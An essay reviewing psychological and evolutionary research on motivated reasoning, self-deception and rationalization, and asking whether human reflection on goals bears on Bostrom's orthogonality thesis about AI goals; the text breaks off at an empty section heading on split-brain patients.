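# Motivated Reasoning, Self-Deception and Evolved Drives: Does Human Reflection Support the Orthogonality Thesis?

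## Why human self-deception bears on arguments about AI goals

In motivated reasoning, a person's wishes bias their reasoning towards a particular conclusion. In self-deception, which is closely related, a person forms or keeps a false or slanted belief because of a motive. Psychologists and philosophers have mostly studied the two as sources of human error, but they also bear on a dispute about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal, including a pointless or terrible one. Müller and Cannon replied in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that one would expect an agent with something like human intelligence to reflect on its goals and perhaps revise them, because humans do. How often humans do this, and with what results, is a question for psychology.

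Suppose that a woman who enjoys meat reads an argument against eating it: farmed pigs suffer badly, she has plenty of other food, and it is wrong to cause bad suffering without need. She cannot find a flaw in the argument. She may look for a reason to reject it anyway and decide, perhaps, that a single shopper makes no difference. She may accept the conclusion and tell her friends that eating meat is wrong, but go on eating it. Or she may stop, in which case someone watching her at dinner could not tell whether she had come to care about pigs for their own sake or had noticed that her new friends were vegetarians who thought less of people who ate meat.

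The difference matters because the dispute about AI concerns final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake. An agent wants an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. If the woman gave up meat to please her friends, she changed her diet without changing her final goals.

### Motivated reasoning, rationalization and self-deception

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and she distinguished two kinds. An accuracy motive is a wish to reach the true conclusion, whatever it may be, while a directional motive is a wish to reach a particular one. Both work through ordinary thinking, by affecting which memories, rules and strategies a person uses. A student who wants to believe that she will do well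 at university may recall her successes more readily than her failures, without noticing that she has searched only part of her memory, and may then build a theory of why her personality suits academic work.

Experimenters can strengthen the accuracy motive, for instance by telling people they will have to justify their judgements to others. In the studies Kunda reviewed, people given such instructions relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. The instructions worked only if people received them before seeing the evidence, which suggests that they changed how people took in the evidence. But someone who lacks a sound method gains little from trying harder, and in one study people who expected to justify themselves let irrelevant information sway their predictions more than others did.

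Directional motives have a limit too. On Kunda's account, people draw the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. The meat eater needs an excuse she can take seriously. If every excuse fails, she may have to accept the conclusion she was resisting, so a good argument can sometimes persuade someone despite a strong motive to reject it.

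Psychologists now mostly use the term "motivated reasoning" more narrowly. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, reserve it for cases in which a directional motive, the desire to reach a particular conclusion, is strong and outweighs the accuracy motive. They treat the two motives as separate, so a person can have both at once, though other researchers place them at opposite ends of one scale. Their example is a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is bad for her health. She may resist the news because it would spoil her enjoyment, or because being a coffee drinker is part of how she sees herself. Researchers have not settled whether every case stems from a threat to self-image.

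A slanted conclusion does not by itself prove that someone had a motive for reaching it. In the 1970s critics pointed out that people who start from different beliefs will read the same evidence differently, even if they have no wish to reach a particular conclusion. Someone who grew up hearing that pigs feel very little may doubt the argument against meat for that reason alone. Kunda thought that this explanation could no longer account for all the findings. Her best evidence came from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their conduct clashes with their beliefs or their picture of themselves. People who have freely argued against their own opinion tend to shift their opinion to match, but they did not when experimenters gave them a tranquilizer. That result is hard to explain by prior beliefs alone. The critics' objection still applies to any single study that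 measures only what people conclude.

A person rationalizes, in the sense used here, when the reasons she gives for a judgement or an act are not what produced it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe a customer, Dana, whose newspaper seller gives her a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She notices and wants to keep it. She tells herself that a man who cannot count change should not be selling newspapers, and that last week his papers were wet. If she had seen another customer keep the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

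Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two tests for such cases. The first is whether Dana would keep her conclusion, with new reasons or with none, if she lost her current ones. The second is whether she would still find her reasons good enough if she no longer wanted to keep the money. A rationalizer keeps the conclusion in the first case and loses confidence in the reasons in the second. Schwitzgebel and Ellis treat these results as signs of rationalization, not as a definition, because a rationalizer sometimes runs out of excuses and sometimes happens on an excellent one. Experimenters can approximate the first test by rebutting people's reasons one after another, and the second by varying what people stand to gain.

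Self-deception is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal definition in which a motive or emotion leads a person to acquire and keep a seemingly false belief despite contrary evidence, and she may act in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. In Van Leeuwen's *Self-Deception* (2013), for example, a businesswoman whose firm shows signs of failing insists that things are picking up and takes out a loan.

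Philosophers disagree about whether she must also, somewhere in her mind, believe that the firm is failing. An older view treats self-deception as similar to lying to someone else, which requires the deceiver to know the truth. This is puzzling, because a person who knows she is playing a trick on herself should not fall for it. Some philosophers reply by dividing the mind into parts. Others, including Alfred Mele, say the person need not know the truth. On their view, she deceives herself if a desire biases how she handles the evidence and leaves her with a false belief that her own evidence tells against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Mele's view with Josh, who loves a certain gourmet chocolate and hopes that exploited farmers did not produce it. Wrongly believing that the chocolate is free of exploitation would trouble him less than wrongly believing that it isn't,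 so he weighs the evidence unevenly and can deceive himself without ever having known the truth. The argument about AI goals does not depend on which view is right, since on both a motive has shaped a belief.

The three phenomena often occur together, but one can occur without another. If motivated reasoning happens to end in a true belief, there is no self-deception. Dana may rationalize and still know, at some level, that she is keeping another person's money.

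### Evolved drives and reproductive success

Many of the motives that distort people's reasoning are evolved drives. An evolved drive is a motive, such as the desire for status, sex, food or the care of kin, that people have because it helped their ancestors reproduce. It is not itself a wish to reproduce. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, uses hunger to illustrate this difference. People eat because they are hungry, and they need not think about metabolism to want food. Hunger evolved because food supplies the raw material for metabolism, and animals that felt hunger outcompeted animals that did not.

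To call a trait an adaptation is therefore to make a claim about the past. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) argues that the human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it does people any good today. Symons also cites fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. Some of them would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours in exchange for enough tobacco and cannabis to last half a day, and walk home. The habit ruined their health and kept the men poor, and poorer men were less likely to find wives. Symons did not find this puzzling, because nothing in evolutionary theory implies that smoking should help anyone reproduce. The drugs are recent arrivals that act on much older brain mechanisms.

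Tooby and Cosmides (2015) conclude that selection built mechanisms to fit recurring ancestral conditions, not individuals who strive for reproductive success in whatever circumstances they meet. They had earlier described organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than … fitness-maximizers", a line quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*. Everyday life supports this. An article in Discover lists contraception, adopting unrelated children and vows of celibacy among the things people do that no gene-spreading machine would.

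A couple who use contraception may still be following their evolved drives for sex, comfort and status, none of which has reproduction as its goal. Such examples therefore don't prove that people have reasoned their way free of their evolved goals. To prove that, we would need a case in which reflection overruled the drive itself. A person can also act on a drive without knowing it. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people hide some motives from themselves in order to hide them better from others.

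### The orthogonality thesis and the dilemma

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and final goals as two "orthogonal axes", meaning that how clever an agent is does not settle what it wants. An agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. His examples include an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He deliberately does not require an agent's goals to be sensible. He illustrates this with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and says only that the man could still be extremely good at getting what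 he wants.

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, so it does not imply that every combination of intelligence and goals is likely or easy to build. Bostrom also allows some exceptions. Very complex goals may need a good deal of memory, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action would support the thesis, because then no discovery about what is good could by itself give an agent a new motive. But the thesis does not depend on Hume's view, since a strong enough standing desire might outweigh any motive that a moral belief supplied.

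Müller and Cannon call this means-ends skill instrumental intelligence, and contrast it with general intelligence, the broad range of human abilities, which on their view includes reflecting on goals. In their comparison, a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. One might object that the general's final goal, winning, hasn't changed. In their chess example, which supports their view better, an adult playing against a small child may see that the point of the game is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win.

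Müller and Cannon use the distinction between general and instrumental intelligence to challenge the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity. The argument's first premise is that AI may come to surpass human intelligence and escape human control, and its second is that an AI of any intelligence could have any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first and instrumental intelligence in the second. If it means instrumental intelligence in both, they cannot see how a system that merely optimizes within a given task would threaten humanity's survival, though they grant that it could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. If it means general intelligence in both, they cannot see why the system would never question its goals.

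Müller and Cannon support their point about general intelligence by appealing to what they call an empirical fact, that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. The idea of general intelligence also comes from the human case, so humans are the natural place to check whether reflection changes goals. The appeal is much weaker if people mostly use reflection to defend what they wanted all along. But if reflection does change people's final goals, at least one kind of general intelligence can revise its final goals by reflecting on them. Neither result could settle a thesis about all possible agents, because humans are a narrow sample. Bostrom describes human minds as a small and fairly tight cluster in the space of possible minds.

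### The service hypothesis and the revision hypothesis

According to the service hypothesis, reasoning mostly helps people satisfy the drives they already have and leaves those drives unchanged. According to the revision hypothesis, reasoning can change what people want for its own sake, and sometimes does. Both could be true, since reasoning could serve existing drives nearly all the time and still occasionally change one. Much of the disagreement is about how often such changes happen and under what conditions.

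The service hypothesis predicts that people's reasons follow their motives. If what they stand to gain changes but the facts do not, their arguments should shift towards whatever now benefits them, and if their reasons are refuted, they should keep the conclusion. The revision hypothesis requires that reasoning can influence people independently of their motives. If so, some people should hold to an argument after it begins to conflict with their interests, and some should change their minds when their reasons are refuted.

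One question is whether greater ability weakens the bias. If reasoning serves the drives, more able people may just produce better excuses. Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that neither academic intelligence nor philosophical training protects against rationalization, and that both may make it worse. The revision hypothesis fits better with a bias that shrinks as ability grows. But of the three questions, this one bears least directly on the orthogonality thesis, because accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal. A person could lose every bias about the facts and still want exactly what she wanted before, which is compatible with the thesis.

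The remaining question is whether reflection changes what people do when the change requires a sacrifice. Under the service hypothesis, reflection should change what people think and say, but change what they do only when that is easy or brings some other reward. If the revision hypothesis is right, some people should give up money, comfort or a favourite food because an argument convinced them. A sacrifice alone doesn't settle the question, since one that others can see may earn the person a good reputation. Better evidence would come from people who make the sacrifice in private and keep making it.

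Answers to these questions can concern beliefs, means or final goals, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others. The meat eater who accepts that pigs suffer has changed a belief. If she switches to lentils because she has learned that they are better for her heart, she has changed her means to health. She gains a new final goal only if she comes to care about pigs for their own sake. Similarly, Hutmacher and colleagues note that it may be easier to win a conservative's support for climate policy by appealing to the protection of God's creation than by criticizing capitalism. A conservative who is persuaded this way has a new opinion about policy but keeps the older commitment that produced it.

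Final goals do change. Bostrom himself describes someone who doesn't especially like children now but decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. He adds that the decision may serve a final goal she already has, such as becoming a person who cares about someone else in that way. Love of one's child is also one of the clearest examples of an evolved drive.

Cushman argues that people who rationalize an action often adopt the desires they made up to explain it. In one experiment he cites, researchers tricked people into thinking they had subliminally chosen between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Those who believed they had picked Greece came to like it more. Cushman thinks this tendency is useful on the whole, because it lets people learn from instincts, habits and customs that did not come from reasoning. If he is right, rationalization can create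 desires as well as defend existing ones, and the service hypothesis is too simple. Yet liking Greece more is hardly a new final goal, and these people did not come to like it more by thinking about its merits. Supporting the revision hypothesis would require cases in which reasoning changed a final goal.

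## Evolutionary theories of self-deception and reasoning

People often form slanted beliefs, although one would expect natural selection to favour accurate ones. An animal that misjudges where the water is, or how fast a leopard can run, will tend to leave fewer offspring. Several biologists and psychologists think that slanted beliefs benefited our ancestors, usually by helping them deceive or persuade other people. Others think that these beliefs are a side effect of some useful ability, or simply a defect. Which explanation we accept affects how likely the revision hypothesis looks. If selection shaped reasoning to defend people's drives to others, it would be a little surprising to find reasoning that changes those drives.

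### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The best-known evolutionary explanation of self-deception began as a remark in Robert Trivers's foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Trivers wrote that if deceit is fundamental to animal communication, selection must strongly favour the ability to spot it. That should in turn favour a degree of self-deception, which keeps some facts and motives unconscious so that the deceiver does not betray them. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, wrote that Trivers's sentence might have the "highest ratio of profundity to words" in the history of social science.

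In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000), Trivers argues that two individuals who do not share all their genes have partly different reproductive interests, so one can often gain by misleading the other. The victim loses, so selection favours victims who notice, and animals that catch a deceiver often attack it. A person who lies about something important is therefore under stress, which may show in his eyes, his voice or his sweaty palms. If he believes what he is saying, he shows none of these signs. In Edge's *Deceit and Self-Deception*, Trivers adds that conscious lying is mentally demanding, especially when the lie is detailed or has to be kept up for a long time. Someone who has made part of the lie unconscious should have more attention left for other tasks.

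If Dana, who kept the newspaper seller's $20 bill, had persuaded herself that she never noticed it, she could deny it without seeming nervous. She would also have some protection if the seller found out, because people tend to punish an honest mistake less than a lie. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, count this reduced retribution as a further advantage of self-deception. They also extend the theory beyond particular lies, arguing that people who overrate themselves show more confidence than the facts warrant, and that confidence brings social rewards.

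The theory depends on there being others to deceive, since Trivers could see almost no benefit to a solitary organism in misrepresenting the world to itself. He proposed that the mind stores both a true and a false version of the facts, with the false one tending to be conscious and the true one unconscious, because other people see the products of the conscious mind first. His evidence included experiments in which Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices and measured how much they sweated. Some people failed to recognise their own voices although their skin responded as if they had. People began to deny their own voices after experimenters made them feel bad about themselves, which suggests that the denial was motivated. But Trivers also mentions research in which familiar people's voices produced a stronger skin response than strangers' voices, so the response may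 show only that a voice is familiar.

He found self-deception in much of ordinary life. In one survey, 94% of professors placed themselves in the top half of their profession. A husband and wife may each see themselves as a long-suffering altruist and the other as hopelessly selfish. He also described himself as an unconscious petty thief who for at least forty years had pocketed other people's pens, matches and chalk without noticing. He once took a Jamaican school principal's keys off the desk between them, and he had begun to sometimes steal chalk he needed for his own lecture. He almost never stole from an empty office, where he would notice his hand moving towards a good pen and stop. The theory could explain this, since a thief has more need to look innocent when the owner is watching. Absent-mindedness could also explain it, since it is more likely when someone is busy talking.

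Self-deception gives the deceiver a mistaken picture of the world, especially of other people, and keeps information in one part of the mind from reaching other parts. It can spread only if the gains from fooling others exceed the losses from acting on false beliefs. Storing the truth might reduce those losses, but only if it still influences what the person does, and behavior that fits the truth may give her away just as a nervous voice would.

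The theory makes predictions that could turn out false. Conscious liars should give signs that listeners can use to detect the lie. People who believe a falsehood should persuade others better than people who know it is false, a prediction researchers have since tested in the laboratory. Self-deception should be stronger in front of a suspicious audience with something to lose, and weak or absent when a person is alone. If the person's memory still holds the truth, she should also be able to recover it once the audience has gone. A person who slants her beliefs just as much in private, and never recovers the facts, would suffer all the harms of self-deception without the benefit that Trivers described.

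### Reasoning as persuasion

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that human reasoning evolved mainly to find arguments that will persuade others and to judge the arguments that others offer. On their account, people learn a great deal from what others tell them, but they would soon be exploited if they believed everything and would miss much that was true if they believed only close friends. Arguments help because a listener who does not trust a speaker can still check whether the speaker's reasons support the conclusion.

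Mercier and Sperber predict that people will be one-sided when they produce reasons, because a speaker who wants to win has little use for arguments against his own position. They expect people to be more careful when judging someone else's reasons, because a listener who cannot tell good arguments from bad ones will be misled. A person thinking alone will mostly find support for what she already believed, much as people in Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model look for moral reasons after they have judged. A group whose members disagree but want the right answer should do better. As evidence, Mercier and Sperber cite logic puzzles that most people fail on their own but many groups solve after discussion.

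Mercier and Sperber's theory, unlike Trivers's, does not require people to store the truth and hide it. The meat eater can stop looking once she finds an excuse that sounds good enough, without secretly knowing that it is bad. A friend who doesn't like bacon may see the flaw at once. The theory would be hard to defend if people judged their own arguments as critically as other people's, or if discussion did not improve their answers.

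Self-deception is puzzling because it seems to require one person to be both deceiver and deceived. Kurzban (2011), in *Two problems with "self-deception"*, accepts that being wrong can be a good social strategy but doubts that there is a single self to deceive. He sees the mind as many specialised parts, or modules, which do not all have the same information. One module speaks for the rest, as a press secretary speaks for a government. A press secretary can deny a scandal most convincingly if nobody has told him about it, and his ignorance does not mean that the government has deceived itself. Von Hippel and Trivers solve the puzzle in a similar way, by separating conscious from unconscious memories and attitudes, and automatic from controlled thinking.

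Kurzban's solution depends on how divided the mind is. Jerry Fodor, reviewing Kurzban's book *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* in the London Review of Books, described the strong version of the idea as a mind of little agents who hardly talk to one another, and treated what is right and wrong about it as an open question. A weaker version, in which the part of the mind that speaks lacks some information that other parts have, would be enough to explain self-deception.

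### When overconfidence pays

In the theories described so far, a false belief benefits its holder by changing what other people believe. Johnson and Fowler's *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009, revised 2011) showed mathematically that overconfidence can spread even if nobody else can see it.

In their model, two individuals find a prize, such as a carcass or a vacant territory, that is worth *r* in reproductive success. One is more capable and would win a fight. Each decides separately whether to claim the prize. A fight reduces each one's reproductive success by *c*.

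| What happens | Gain to the individual |
|---|---|
| It makes no claim | 0 |
| It claims the prize and the rival does not | *r* |
| Both claim and it is the stronger | *r* − *c* |
| Both claim and it is the weaker | −*c* |

An individual's expected gain is therefore *p*<sub>W</sub>(*r* − *c*) − *p*<sub>L</sub>*c* + *p*<sub>O</sub>*r*, where *p*<sub>W</sub>, *p*<sub>L</sub> and *p*<sub>O</sub> are the probabilities of winning a fight, losing one, and taking the prize unopposed.

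If both individuals could judge each other perfectly, they would never fight, because the weaker would stand aside. But each misjudges the rival's capability by an amount *ε*, which is equally likely to be too high or too low. Each also adds a fixed bias *k* to its estimate of its own capability, where zero means unbiased and a positive value means overconfident. Each individual claims the prize whenever it thinks it would win.

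Now suppose that everyone's bias equals the error, so that *k* = *ε*. An individual that overestimates its rival also overestimates itself by the same amount, so it never walks away from a prize it would have won. But when it underestimates its rival, it claims prizes against rivals that are stronger by up to 2*ε*, and loses the fight.

The numbers below are for a population of this kind. The difference in capability between two individuals follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and *ε* is 0.5. Each row gives the results of 100 encounters with overconfident members of the population.

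| | Prizes taken | Fights | Net gain if *r* = 2, *c* = 1 | Net gain if *r* = 1, *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident member (*k* = 0.5) | 50.0 | 34.1 | 66 | 16 |
| Unbiased newcomer (*k* = 0) | 40.4 | 21.9 | 59 | 19 |
| Underconfident newcomer (*k* = −0.5) | 32.9 | 8.5 | 57 | 24 |

Overconfident individuals do best when the prize is worth twice the cost of a fight, and newcomers of the other two types die out. When prize and cost are equal, both types of newcomer do better than the overconfident majority. Compared with an overconfident individual, an underconfident newcomer gives up 17.1 prizes and avoids 25.6 fights, so it breaks even when the prize is worth 1.5 times the cost of a fight. Johnson and Fowler prove that this threshold holds for errors of any size. If the ratio of prize to cost, *r*/*c*, is above 3/2, a population with *k* = *ε* can resist newcomers with any other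 level of confidence and is the only stable outcome.

When the ratio of the prize's value to the loss from fighting is between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals is stable, and so is an unbiased population if the errors are small enough. Below 1/3, underconfidence can take over. When Johnson and Fowler simulated errors that varied in size, following a normal distribution, the threshold for overconfidence fell to about 0.7, so it could spread even where the loss from a fight exceeded the value of the prize. If winners lost only a fifth as much as losers, the threshold fell to 0.45. In these simulations, unbiased beliefs were stable only at one exact ratio. The bias also grew with the errors, so on this model people should be most overconfident, or most fearful, in the situations they understand least.

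The model leaves out bluffing, though Johnson and Fowler allow that bluffing might add to the benefits of overconfidence. Biologists have often doubted that bluffing can last, since selection should favour rivals who ignore unfounded displays of confidence. The same doubt applies to Trivers's theory, because if everyone is sincerely overconfident, listeners should learn to discount confidence. One answer is that testing a rival's confidence can be risky. John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker argued in 1976 that bluffing is more likely among animals with dangerous weapons, where challenging a bluffer may lead to serious injury.

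A more serious difficulty is that the individuals decide whether to claim the prize based only on whether they think they would win, ignoring the prize's value and the harm a fight would do. When prizes are valuable, this rule makes an unbiased individual too timid, and overconfidence corrects for that. An individual with accurate beliefs and a bolder rule could do just as well. Johnson and Fowler concede that willingness to take risks could produce the same behaviour, but argue that overconfidence takes less effort than working out the expected result of each contest.

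Pinker objects to every theory in which a false belief is useful without an audience. If someone keeps dressing too warmly, he says, she should change her rule about when to put on a sweater. She could instead adjust her thermometer to show 70°F when it is really 65°F, but then on a freezing night it would read 35° and she would leave her potted plants outside to die. Similarly, a person who should take a gamble with a 35% chance of success does not need to believe that the chance is 70%. She needs only to be willing to act on anything above 30%. The argument is strong when many decisions depend on the same belief, but much weaker when only one does. An overestimate of one's own strength could affect decisions about fighting, hunting and climbing, which counts against inflating that belief. But selection can act only on the variations that arise, and an inflated belief might have arisen before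 a better rule did.

Pinker also denies that bias of this kind is self-deception. In his view, a self-deceiver must have two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one not, and the part of the mind with the accurate one must control what the other part learns. This is stricter than Mele's view, which does not require the self-deceiver to know the truth. The individuals in Johnson and Fowler's model would not count as self-deceivers on either view, since their bias is built in and they have no wish to think well of themselves.

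### Self-deception in private

Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, argues that self-deception may have evolved because it benefits the individual, whether or not it fools anyone else. Even Trivers allowed for this, suggesting that a person who sees past setbacks as blessings in disguise may cope better with the future, though he wondered whether to call that self-deception or just optimism. Pinker's thermometer objection applies here too, because selection could have made people more persistent without making them misjudge their chances.

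Theories of self-signalling hold that people act partly to give themselves evidence of their own good qualities. The economists Ronit Bodner and Dražen Prelec suggested that people do not fully know their own characters and infer them from what they do. Someone may give to charity partly to learn that she is generous, and if so, she has a motive not to notice that this was why she gave. In an experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, people held their arms in very cold water for longer if they had heard that this was a sign of a healthy heart, and for less time if they had heard the opposite. Most denied that they had tried to do so. This could not improve their hearts, but it could give them good news about their health. Self-signalling explains how people could fool themselves in private, but it does not by itself explain why selection would have left them so keen on good news about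 themselves.

Yong, Li and Kanazawa, in *Not So Much Rational but Rationalizing* (2021), propose that people evolved to want a coherent account of themselves and the world, even when an accurate one is available. They trace the idea to Ernest Jones, who wrote in 1908 that people feel a need to give a logical and continuous account of themselves. People often cannot check whether an explanation is true, but they can quickly check whether it fits what they already believe, and a good fit lets them act decisively. This check can fail, because a false explanation can fit other false beliefs. Shared stories also help large groups cooperate. Yong and colleagues also claim that only humans rationalize, but they call this speculative because animals cannot tell anyone their reasons.

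Motivated reasoning may have no benefit. The online essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* gives the example of someone playing a computer game at ten in the evening who knows it is time for bed, but tells himself that this is not a natural stopping point and that half an hour will make no difference. Nobody else is involved, so the excuse is hard to explain as a way of persuading others. Even when there is an audience, excuses often make things worse, as when someone defends himself although an apology would obviously be better received.

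According to the essay, the human brain contains two planners that do not yet work well together. The old one seeks whatever will feel good soon, while the newer one deals with the distant future, reputation and what the person has been taught is right. The old planner has always sent different outputs to the rest of the brain until one brought a reward, and in humans these outputs have come to include excuses sent to the new planner. Motivated reasoning would then be a harmful side effect of a recent ability that was useful on the whole. Huang and Bargh (2011) offer a similar account, in which goals drove behaviour before any central self evolved and can still direct it without that self, sometimes misleading the person.

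Evolution would normally remove a harmful trait, given time, but *Why Motivated Reasoning?* argues that general long-range planning is very recent. It adds that people still differ greatly in intelligence, which suggests that the human brain is still evolving. A commenter on the essay thinks that selection may never remove motivated reasoning, because any brain that plans by searching for thoughts that seem good will tend to avoid unpleasant ones. Another points out that the two planners do not easily explain why people overestimate their chances in a lottery or a competition, where the mistake brings no immediate reward unless the belief itself is rewarding.

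Yong and colleagues and the essay both suppose that the tendency is recent and perhaps unique to humans, but they disagree about whether it is an adaptation. Evidence from other species would help because, as the essay acknowledges, the tendency is much more likely to have been useful if many other mammals reason this way. So far nobody has a good way to tell whether dogs or mice do.

### Which theories let reasoning change goals

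Trivers's theory fits the service hypothesis best. A woman may sincerely believe that she gives to charity out of kindness while an unconscious wish for status determines how much she gives and who hears about it. If she reflects on her goals, she examines the story she tells about them, and she may revise that story without changing her wish for status. On Kurzban's account, she may also have no single final goal, because different parts of her mind pursue different things. Johnson and Fowler's model concerns beliefs about capability and has no bearing on whether goals can change.

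Mercier and Sperber's theory is more favourable to the revision hypothesis. If people evolved to recognise good arguments, one person can persuade another against her wishes. But the argument has to start from something the listener already accepts. The argument against eating meat rests on the premise that it is wrong to cause serious suffering unnecessarily. A listener who already cares about suffering can learn from it that her concern should cover pigs, but one who does not care has no reason to accept the premise. It is debatable whether the first listener has gained a new final goal or has only seen what an old one implies.

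A wish for coherence could also change goals. The meat eater has a taste for pork, a dislike of cruelty and a belief that pigs suffer, and she can reduce the conflict by giving up any one of them. Yong and colleagues' account allows her to give up the taste, but it also says that people tend to choose the explanation they prefer, and doubting that pigs suffer much would be easier for her. The essay's two planners also allow goals to change. If the newer planner contains what a person has been taught about right and wrong, teaching could give it aims that the older planner does not share, though the older one would keep searching for ways around them.

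Cushman's view of rationalization explains most clearly how new desires could arise. A habit or custom can contain information that nobody has put into words. For example, a cook may boil kidney beans hard before simmering them because her mother always did. If asked why, she might guess that raw beans contain something harmful that boiling destroys. She has made up this reason, but it is correct, and she can now use it to decide what to do with a bean her mother never cooked. Yong and colleagues, summarising Cushman, call such reasons "useful fictions".

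A desire that someone makes up in this way could be more fundamental than a new liking for Greece. A man who has always walked home along the river may conclude that he loves the river and later pay more for a flat beside it. If he comes to want the view for its own sake, he has gained a final goal by explaining his own behaviour to himself, without considering whether rivers are worth loving. Cushman's process makes explicit what was already in a person's instincts and habits, and it would work equally well on cruel and kind habits. Cushman's theory does not show that people examine a goal, judge it inadequate and give it up, which is what Müller and Cannon had in mind.

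### The limits of evolutionary argument

Johnson and Fowler's mathematical model refutes the claim that selection must always reward accurate beliefs, but it cannot establish that human overconfidence evolved for the reason they give. That would depend on how much prizes were worth to our ancestors, how much fights harmed them and how badly they misjudged one another, and nobody has measured these things. The model can also produce underconfidence, so the fact that people are often overconfident is weak evidence for it. A bias that changed direction when the stakes changed, as the model predicts, would be better evidence.

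The professors who rated themselves so highly could be rehearsing for an audience, as Trivers thought, but they could equally be cheering themselves up, keeping their life stories coherent or avoiding an unpleasant thought. Each of these theories was partly designed to explain findings like this one, so experimenters have to test points on which the theories disagree. They can give people an audience or take it away, pay them for accuracy, or check whether people who profess a false belief still have access to the truth.

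Even a well-supported account of why reasoning evolved would not establish what reasoning can do now. Reading is only about five thousand years old, far too recent for a dedicated mechanism to have evolved, and people read with parts of the brain that evolved for other purposes. Reflection on final goals could also depend on abilities that evolved for other purposes, even if Trivers is right about why people hide their motives from themselves.

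## Experiments on the reasons people give after they have judged

If Kurzban is right that the part of the mind that speaks can lack information that other parts have, people should sometimes explain their own behaviour wrongly without lying. This is hard to check in ordinary life because usually nobody knows the true cause. Experimenters can check it by causing the behaviour themselves and then asking people to explain it.

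### Misreported causes of choice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the best-known experiments of this kind. In one, presented as a consumer survey, interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because they looked along the row and put off deciding until the end. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it might have mattered when asked about it directly.

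In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, from 10% to 20%. Students who answered "Tide" could nearly always remember the pairs, but they explained their answer by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. People also credited influences that had no measurable effect. Another 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib did not measurably change the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read the description thought it had increased that impact.

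Nisbett and Wilson also described some of their experiments to people who had not taken part, and these outsiders made much the same mistakes as the participants. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly explain their own choices from general beliefs about what makes people do such things, rather than by observing the causes. For example, a shopper who believes that people like stockings for their knit and sheerness gives these as her own reasons. She will often be right, but only because the same general beliefs would often let her explain a stranger's choice correctly.

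Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A cause that someone overlooks may also have worked only in combination with the one she names. For example, "ocean" and "moon" might not have brought Tide to mind if her mother had never used it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that critics of introspection have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. It argues that a shopper could be wrong about the causes and still be right about the process, such as which features she compared.

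More recent work also suggests that people know a good deal about how they choose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options, such as rental homes, that differed in several ways, and then described how they had decided. The researchers used computational models to infer the method from the choices. Accuracy varied a lot, but many people described their method very well, and they did better than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. This is compatible with the stocking experiment, because people expect the rent to affect which flat they choose but do not expect the order of goods on a table to affect which pair they like.

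The causes that people missed in these experiments were not evolved drives. Nisbett and Wilson chose matters in which people had little pride at stake, so that they would have no strong reason to hide anything from themselves, but people still gave wrong explanations. A man who says he gave to charity out of kindness, when he wanted to impress his neighbours, may be deceiving himself in the way Trivers described. He may also be making the same mistake as the stocking shopper, and we cannot tell which from his explanation alone.

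### Split-brain patients and switched choices

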